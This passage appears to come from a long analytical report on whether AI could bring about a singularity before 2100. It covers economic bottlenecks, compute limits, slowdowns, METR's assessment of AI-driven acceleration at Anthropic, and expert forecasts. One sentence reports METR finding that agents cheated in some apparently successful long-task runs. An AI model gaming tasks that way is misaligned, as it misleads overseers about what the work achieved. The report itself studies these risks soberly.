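The same arithmetic applies inside an AI company. If chips for experiments account for two-thirds of research output, as in Ho and Whitfill's example, and σ is 0.3, unlimited AI labour would speed up the research by only about 20%. More labour cannot replace the experiments, because an idea for training a model may look excellent and still fail when tried. But cleverer researchers waste fewer experiments, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. How much this helps depends on how well results from small experiments carry over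 to large models. Nobody has measured σ well for AI research, and a value taken from the whole economy may be too low for a laboratory that can redesign its work every month.

Bottlenecks also explain why computing has changed the economy less than expected. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann similarly argues in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that a device that takes far more measurements from a drop of blood is of little use to doctors until biology and pathology catch up.

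Jones and Tonetti call these slow tasks "weak links" and simulate how quickly they might disappear. In one simulation, AI continues the automation of the past seventy years. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be on the present trend. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These numbers come from a preliminary draft, but comparing the simulations is more informative than looking at either alone, because both have the same weak links and differ mainly in how quickly machines get better at the remaining tasks.

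Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The slow simulation assumes that AI will be like the tractor or the spreadsheet, which took over particular tasks and left people the rest. Human-level AI with capable robots could take over nearly all the rest, so anyone who still predicts slow growth in that case has to say which tasks would remain.

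Jones and Tonetti suggest some tasks that might never be automated, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. If 5% of tasks can never be automated and machines become infinitely good at the other 95%, output rises about 3.6-fold at a σ of 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. That could prevent explosive economic growth forever. But robots may well learn to rewire buildings, and most of the other examples are tasks for which we might just prefer a human being. A shortage of kindergarten teachers doesn't slow the design of drugs or chips. The weak links that could block a singularity are tasks within research and manufacturing, and it is hard to name one that only a person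 could ever do.

### Chips, power and money

Thorstad's remaining objection is that hardware growth, like all growth of this kind, will end eventually, and chips already face physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms wide, packing them more densely makes them overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

Where the ascent ends matters more, and Ord lists several possible ceilings, from the limits of silicon chips and neural networks to the limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not predict a chaotic system. Most of these ceilings could be far above human intelligence, in which case a singularity would happen before progress levelled off. The only item on the list that would prevent a singularity is the possibility that the ascent stalls early because of some weakness in the AI that began it. A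 shortage of training data could similarly stall progress on skills that nobody has written down.

Ord also thinks the loop's speed has a limit. Engineers can improve the programs around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. If each round of improvement needs some minimum time, progress eventually becomes exponential rather than reaching infinity in a finite time. Growth could still be very fast. With a minimum of three months and a 50% gain per round, AI would become five times better every year.

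The supply of computing is a more immediate constraint. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power was growing about 3.3-fold a year. Part of this growth comes from better chips, but much of it comes from increased spending, which can't keep rising this fast for long. If companies spent 1% of world output on AI chips and doubled the amount every year, they would be spending all of world output in less than seven years. Electricity use can't keep growing at this pace either, and building power stations adds further delay. So if human-level AI needs far more computing than companies can buy during the present boom, it could arrive decades later than the recent trend suggests.

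Slower growth in computing still adds up over 74 years, though. If spending on chips rose only as fast as the world economy, at 3% a year, and a dollar bought twice as much computing only every ten years, which is very slow by past standards, the computing bought each year would still be about 1,500 times greater in 2100 than it is now. A shortage of chips, power or money could plausibly delay a singularity from the 2030s to the 2060s. It could delay one until 2100 only if human-level AI needed thousands of times more computing than we can afford today and better software did little to reduce that requirement.

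### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate steps, and that the last is usually the slowest. Organisations, habits and laws have to change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most gained little until the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

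Slow adoption would do little to delay the software loop, because AI companies are the first users of their own models and need nobody's permission to use them for research. It would delay other technologies much more, because hospitals, regulators, builders and mining companies would have to change how they work. New drugs would also still need trials on people, whose bodies would respond no faster than before. But an AI that can do everything a remote employee does could start work in an existing organisation, whereas firms had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electricity. Firms that waited would also face pressure from competitors.

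In the expert survey reviewed by Sarma and colleagues, the median dates for human-level AI and full automation of labour are 69 years apart. This gap is weak evidence for a long delay, because the median date for full automation had moved 48 years closer since the previous survey. A lag of about forty years, like that of electric motors, is a more reasonable pessimistic estimate. If human-level AI arrived in 2047, such a lag would end in 2087.

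### Deliberate slowdown

Governments and companies could also decide to hold AI back. Ord lists several ways to do this: monitoring AI closely, requiring that people keep meaningful control of AI research, limiting how much capability may increase each month, requiring pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and banning some kinds of self-improvement. Monitoring alone would not delay anything, but it would make the other measures easier to enforce. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report how long each round of improvement takes.

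A pause in AI development delays a singularity by about as long as the pause lasts, or less if chips keep improving during it. If AI would otherwise cause a singularity in 2045, a pause would have to last 55 years to push it past 2100. A speed limit starting in 2027 would have to hold progress to about a quarter of its natural pace for the rest of the century to have the same effect.

The length of the delay would depend heavily on the exact limit. Suppose a singularity requires AI a million times more capable than today's on some agreed measure. If AI improved by 2% a month, it would get there in 58 years, by 2085, but at 1% a month it would take 116 years. Governments would first have to agree on the measure, and as the example of Elo shows, the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another.

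No country could pause AI development until 2100 on its own, and the rules would have to outlast many changes of government. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years, so such agreements can last, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested their first nuclear weapons since it took effect. AI may be harder to control because software gets more efficient. If the computing needed for a dangerous system fell by just 10% a year, then after 55 years building one would take only about 0.3% as many chips, and inspectors would have to find much smaller data centres. A pause of five or ten years seems achievable if enough governments become frightened. One that lasts to 2100 would probably need a disaster to create the political will and continued fear to sustain it.

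### Catastrophe

A large enough disaster could prevent a singularity, whether or not anyone wanted that. Human extinction would prevent one permanently if it happened first. Extinction caused by a superintelligence would not count, because a singularity would probably have begun already.

Lesser catastrophes would only postpone a singularity. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, which make most of the world's most advanced chips, might delay it by a decade. Delaying it 74 years, until 2100, would take a collapse that destroyed most industry and kept people from rebuilding it for generations. Engineers needed 79 years to get from the first transistor to today's AI, and survivors who still had books and working machines could retrace their steps faster than that.

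If the chance of such a collapse is 0.1% a year, the chance of one by 2100 is about 7%. At 0.5% a year, it is 31%. But a collapse can prevent a singularity only if it happens first. If a singularity would otherwise arrive in 2050, the chance that a collapse prevents it is only about 2% at the lower rate and 11% at the higher.

AI may raise these odds well before it could cause a singularity. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring forward its dangers, because someone who wants to do harm has to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help an attacker break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

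### Which delays could last until 2100?

Apart from extinction, only two things could permanently prevent a singularity: a limit that keeps AI below the level of skilled researchers, or essential research or manufacturing tasks that machines can never do. Both are possible, but human brains already do this work on about 20 watts, so no law of physics forbids a machine that can do it. Cost is more likely to be a permanent obstacle, though it could fall.

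The other obstacles would only delay a singularity, and whether they would delay it past 2100 depends on when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2080, a 20-year lag in adoption is enough by itself. If it arrives in 2060, the lag has to be 40 years, as long as it was for electric motors. If it arrives in 2035, the delays have to add up to 65 years. Slow adoption, a 10-year pause and a war over Taiwan would add up to about 60, and only if they didn't overlap.

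## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is very probably speeding up research at the companies that build it, but the size of the effect is much harder to determine because the best evidence comes from one company that kept most of it secret. In an intelligence explosion, AI's own work would speed up AI progress, and each gain would make the next one come sooner. Faster progress alone doesn't show that this has begun, since a new training method or a bigger budget can also cause it.

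### Longer tasks and harder measurements

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, measures how hard a task is by how long a human expert takes to finish it. It gives a model many tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and works out the length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's *time horizon*. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes an expert ten hours, but it will fail about half of such tasks.

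METR first estimated in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold each year. More recently, they have doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The newest models are too capable for the test to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for the later model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold. The suite has few very long tasks, METR often has to guess how long people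 would need for them, and the best models already pass nearly everything else. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used other benchmarks to estimate a horizon of around 40 hours for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, although the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours. For an 80% success rate, his estimate was only about six hours.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

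*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially at work that a computer can check, but they were weaker at work that needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

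That weakness matters for AI research. Companies have made their models better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so needs a quick, reliable way to grade them. Nobody can quickly grade the choice of a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether it was a good one.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures of ability. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier data and compared how well each predicted the following months' results.

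Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across the three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. (Epoch used a logarithmic scale for time horizons, so a straight line there means a constant doubling time.)

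The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Companies have not recently trained their models for these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

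Epoch's result is good evidence that AI progress has accelerated, but poor evidence of a self-improving loop. A loop should make the line keep getting steeper, while a switch from one straight line to a steeper one looks more like the effect of a single invention. The switch also came in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much research, so human researchers were mostly responsible for it. However, several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

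### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To find out whether AI was causing any of the acceleration, METR needed data from inside a company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

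METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for unreleased models.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace of progress, relative to before |
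|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing those scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including secret evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change. The METR team was not unanimous about the conclusion.

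METR's estimate is also narrower than some of the headlines. It concerns tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, and METR is uncertain how closely performance on them is linked to broader ability in the real world. AP (2026), by contrast, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the conclusion. For example, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found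 no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public cannot verify this finding, even though the last section showed how much depends on bottlenecks.

There were other limits. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

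Anthropic's own public account had been more cautious. According to Brinsa, the company's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of overall progress as a warning threshold if AI plausibly caused it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

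### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but stressed how uncertain this was. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One employee told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

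*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI did, but a year later. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's pace did not roughly double until late 2025. This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies, since their progress had already sped up.

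A second explanation is that Mythos Preview was a much better model than its predecessors, which would make progress look faster for a while. Including the unreleased models makes this less likely, because they kept improving after the jump. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fit the data quite well.

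Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made the researchers more productive but argues that METR gave it too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth only in the computing used to train models. Researchers also need computing for experiments, and a company has a strong incentive to buy more of it when its researchers suddenly have more ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. By this calculation, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentive to buy the extra computing, so it casts doubt on the 80% figure but does not establish the correct one.

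These objections lower AI's likely share, but not to zero. METR may have had good answers to all of them in the redacted evidence. The public evidence alone is consistent with a share anywhere from a modest minority to nearly all.

### Why faster researchers don't mean equally faster progress

Employees report much larger gains in their own productivity than METR estimates. In informal emoji polls on a chat system, Anthropic's staff said that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at work in October. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

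There are good reasons to distrust such polls. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and its framing, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In contrast to the polls, a controlled trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a follow-up with newer tools, but METR considers the follow-up data unreliable, so there is no good trial of the models of 2026.

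Code output is easier to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers were each adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years earlier, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that researchers who produce eight times as much code get more than twice as much done, provided the code is as good and as concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagree.

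Even an exact measure of how much AI speeds up researchers would overstate how much it speeds up progress, so anyone who quotes a figure should say which of the two it describes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict test for the researchers' speed. By this test, AI makes a company's technical staff four times as productive if the company would be just as happy to have no AI but have those staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour.

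Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, doubling researchers' speed makes software improve only 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). Models also improve through increases in training compute, which faster researchers do not accelerate. If software accounts for half to two-thirds of progress, as Cotra roughly assumes, overall progress becomes only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

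For AI to double the overall pace of AI development, software has to improve two to three times as fast, so researchers have to work about four to nine times as fast. They then use up the easy ideas sooner and need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that Anthropic's researchers would now need to work around ten times as fast.

This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that the staff reported, but the match is not strong evidence. Different assumptions about experiments would give a very different figure, and if the doubling of overall progress came partly from hiring or extra computing, it would have required less help from AI.

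### What AI can do without a researcher

So far, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

AI agents can already do a lot alone when their results are easy to check. METR found in its progress report that they finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In the MirrorCode benchmark, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

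Some of this work feeds directly into AI development. Anthropic regularly tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. But speed is easy to measure, so an agent can try one change after another and keep whatever works. It doesn't get such quick feedback when deciding which experiments are worth running.

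METR's progress report also found agents much weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement or an understanding of what an adversary would do. Errors also build up over a long project. Suppose a project has ten tasks, each as long as the agent's time horizon, meaning that the agent succeeds at each one half the time. If every task depended on the one before and nobody corrected mistakes, the agent would finish the project about once in 1,000 attempts. People therefore still have to check the results and decide what to do next.

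A company could get a large speed-up from such models if people supplied the judgement, but not an intelligence explosion, because the number of people with good judgement would limit the pace.

### Economic output

A singularity would also need faster progress outside AI companies. One sign would be a jump in the growth of output per hour worked, which has averaged about 2% a year in the United States over the long run. At that rate, output per hour takes 35 years to double.

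National statistics show no economic explosion so far, but that is almost no evidence about what is happening inside AI companies. If 10,000 AI researchers each became ten times as productive, that would be like adding 90,000 researchers to a country with about 160 million workers. That is an increase of less than 0.1%, too small to show up in national statistics. An economic effect would appear only after the better models had spread through other industries, which could take years or decades.

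### A temporary speed-up or a self-sustaining one?

The evidence as a whole fits an early stage in which AI does more and more of the routine work while people still direct the research. Research effort in the growth equation has risen sharply, but that doesn't show whether r, the returns to research, is above or below 1, because progress would speed up at first either way.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) checked each link in the loop separately. More capable models have increased the amount of useful research labour much more than he expected. He thinks the case against bottlenecks is only a little stronger, because experiments could still become a bottleneck later. If AI labour alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, the most pessimistic economic estimates are wrong about AI research, because in the last section's example of a strong bottleneck, even unlimited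 AI labour sped up research by only 20%. But if extra computing for experiments caused much of the speedup, as Tadepalli suggests, those estimates could still be right.

The best test will be Anthropic's future pace. Its models now gain about 29 points a year on the company's index, by dprkay's reading of the chart, compared with about 15 before October 2025. If the speed-up was temporary, the pace should fall back towards 15 as the easy ideas run out. If it stays at 29 while computing and hiring grow as before, AI's help is probably increasing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. If it keeps rising well above 29 without faster growth in computing or hiring, a self-sustaining loop becomes the best explanation.

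Anthropic or METR would have to publish how fast computing for experiments is growing, as well as computing for training, since otherwise nobody could tell whether progress came from AI improving its own software or from a larger budget. Evidence from other companies would also help, because a second acceleration at OpenAI would be hard to explain as the late arrival of reasoning training. Tests of judgement matter too, because people would no longer limit the pace if models began to invent training methods as good as the best human ones. Even with full data, one more year might not reveal a small change. A year of scores left METR with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, so a rise from 2 times to 2.5 could easily go unnoticed, though a rise to 4 would be hard to miss.

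## What probability do forecasters give to human-level AI before 2100?

In spring 2026, the typical expert on a regularly surveyed AI panel gave an 80% chance that AI will reach human level at non-physical work before 2100. Forecasters give much lower odds of explosive economic growth. These numbers depend heavily on the exact question, sometimes more than on who answers it.

### What the expert panel expects

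The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on near-term political and economic questions.

The AGI forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey held between 20 April and 11 May. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, an AI system has to be on sale and outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It doesn't need to be able to do physical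 work, and it may cost up to five times as much as the people it outperforms, so it could qualify even if it were too expensive to replace them.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 at all. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances: about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance passes 50% only in about 2057. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

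In the same survey, the institute asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to an effect comparable to agriculture's and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans. Either would easily count as transformative AI, and the experts' combined probability for the two is 35%. Experts had raised their expectations slightly since summer 2025, and superforecasters had raised theirs about twice as much.

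### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Their answers predate most of the progress described in the last section.

AI Impacts asked 1,714 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts asked another 774 researchers when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

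Taken literally, the date for machines that can do every job should not be later than the date for machines that beat people at every task, because jobs are made up of tasks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of researchers. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke.

Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but both questions came with an instruction to consider "feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored that instruction when they pictured whole occupations disappearing. Respondents may also have thought more about physical work when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

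The order of the questions could matter too. Before respondents estimated when full automation would arrive, they had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery probably brings more obstacles to mind than considering "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know which of these differences produced the gap.

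The gap between the two forecasts also looks larger in years than in probabilities. They reach 10% only ten years apart. After that, the forecast for occupations rises by about half a percentage point a year, so a ten-point difference in probability moves its date by about twenty years. The forecast for tasks rises by two points a year, so the same difference moves its date by only five years.

Combining the answers adds more uncertainty. Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. For example, half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually no more than fifty years ahead, so their curves after about 2073 are extrapolation.

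Even the format of the question has a large effect. Researchers who were asked how likely machines were to beat people at every task by given years put the 50% date 34 years ahead. Those who were asked for the years when the probability would reach given levels put it 17 years ahead.

The 2023 survey gives conflicting evidence on whether AI researchers think full human-level AI, including robots, is more likely than not before 2100. Their answers about tasks imply a probability well above 50%, while their answers about occupations imply one slightly below 50%.

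Definitions alone explain little of the difference between forecasts. The AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task more cheaply than people by 2047. Two and a half years later, LEAP's experts gave only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, even though LEAP's definition of AGI sets a much lower standard.

### What forecasters said in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked a question like LEAP's four years earlier, in a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks to humanity. The forecasters worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money. Because answers about 2100 can't be graded until then, the institute partly rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. The forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

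One question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the medians were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

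The 2022 forecasts for AGI by 2100 are close to LEAP's 80% for both groups, but superforecasters now seem to expect AGI much sooner than they did four years ago. In 2022 they gave it a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050, while their LEAP answers imply about 40% by 2047. This comparison is rough because the questions differ.

In a survey after the tournament, the institute this time asked directly about AGI by 2070, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance, and the median expert 25%. A straight line between the superforecasters' tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 would give about 42% by 2070, about three times their median in the later survey.

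Some of the difference is reasonable, because Bostrom might recognise an AGI that was too expensive or clumsy to replace workers. But Hadshar also found inconsistencies, which suggest that people can be very good at forecasting elections without having settled views on AGI. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100. About 26% of them thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

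### The shortest timelines

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its members publish their own forecasts and revise them every few months.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had seen coding agents improve faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

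METR published its assessment of Anthropic. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

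They changed their minds so much because METR's figures surprised them. In August, their most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance that by November AI would speed up progress as much as those figures imply. They may have been far too cautious, or METR's disputed estimate of AI's share of the acceleration may be too high.

But the November forecast depends only partly on how much credit AI deserves. One of its simpler methods extends the recent pace of progress without any further speed-up, and still reaches a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. It extrapolates "research taste", which includes judging which experiments are worth running. Research taste is one of the hardest abilities to measure, and METR still finds AI weak at several tasks that need judgement. This evidence makes 2027 possible, but the date deserves less confidence than the forecasters give it.

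Their longer-range forecasts have been far less confident than the 2027 date suggests. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's dates were 2028 and 2165. Both left a 10% chance that it would arrive after the later date or never. Their forecasts for 2100 were much closer to the typical LEAP expert's than their reputation suggests.

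Other methods give dates between these extremes. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends mostly have central estimates for AGI in the 2030s.

### From human-level AI to a singularity

AI Impacts also asked researchers what would happen after machines could do every task better than people. It asked them how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. In such an explosion, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median answer was about an even chance (41–60%).

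The median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level machines and an 80% chance within thirty years. For machines vastly better than people, the chances were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. About 300 people answered each question, and the medians had hardly changed since 2016.

If there is a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2047, and an 80% chance that explosive technological progress follows within 30 years, then the chance of such progress by 2077 is roughly 40%. Such progress would be close to a singularity as defined here. The estimate would be higher if it included machines that arrive after 2047, and much lower if it used the answers about occupations.

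Forecasts of economic growth are far more modest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a LEAP survey held from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The institute asked experts how fast advanced economies would grow in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly by 2030. The median expert expected 5% a year, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% and in about seven at 10%. Both rates are far below explosive growth. The experts expected emerging economies to grow at close to 6%, little faster than in the 2000s.

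These forecasts assume a scenario that most of the panel seemed to doubt in 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, reports that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. An expert could give that answer either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" or because they saw a 23% chance that everybody would, so the figure isn't the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But it does mean the growth forecasts describe an optimistic case for AI, not what experts expected overall.

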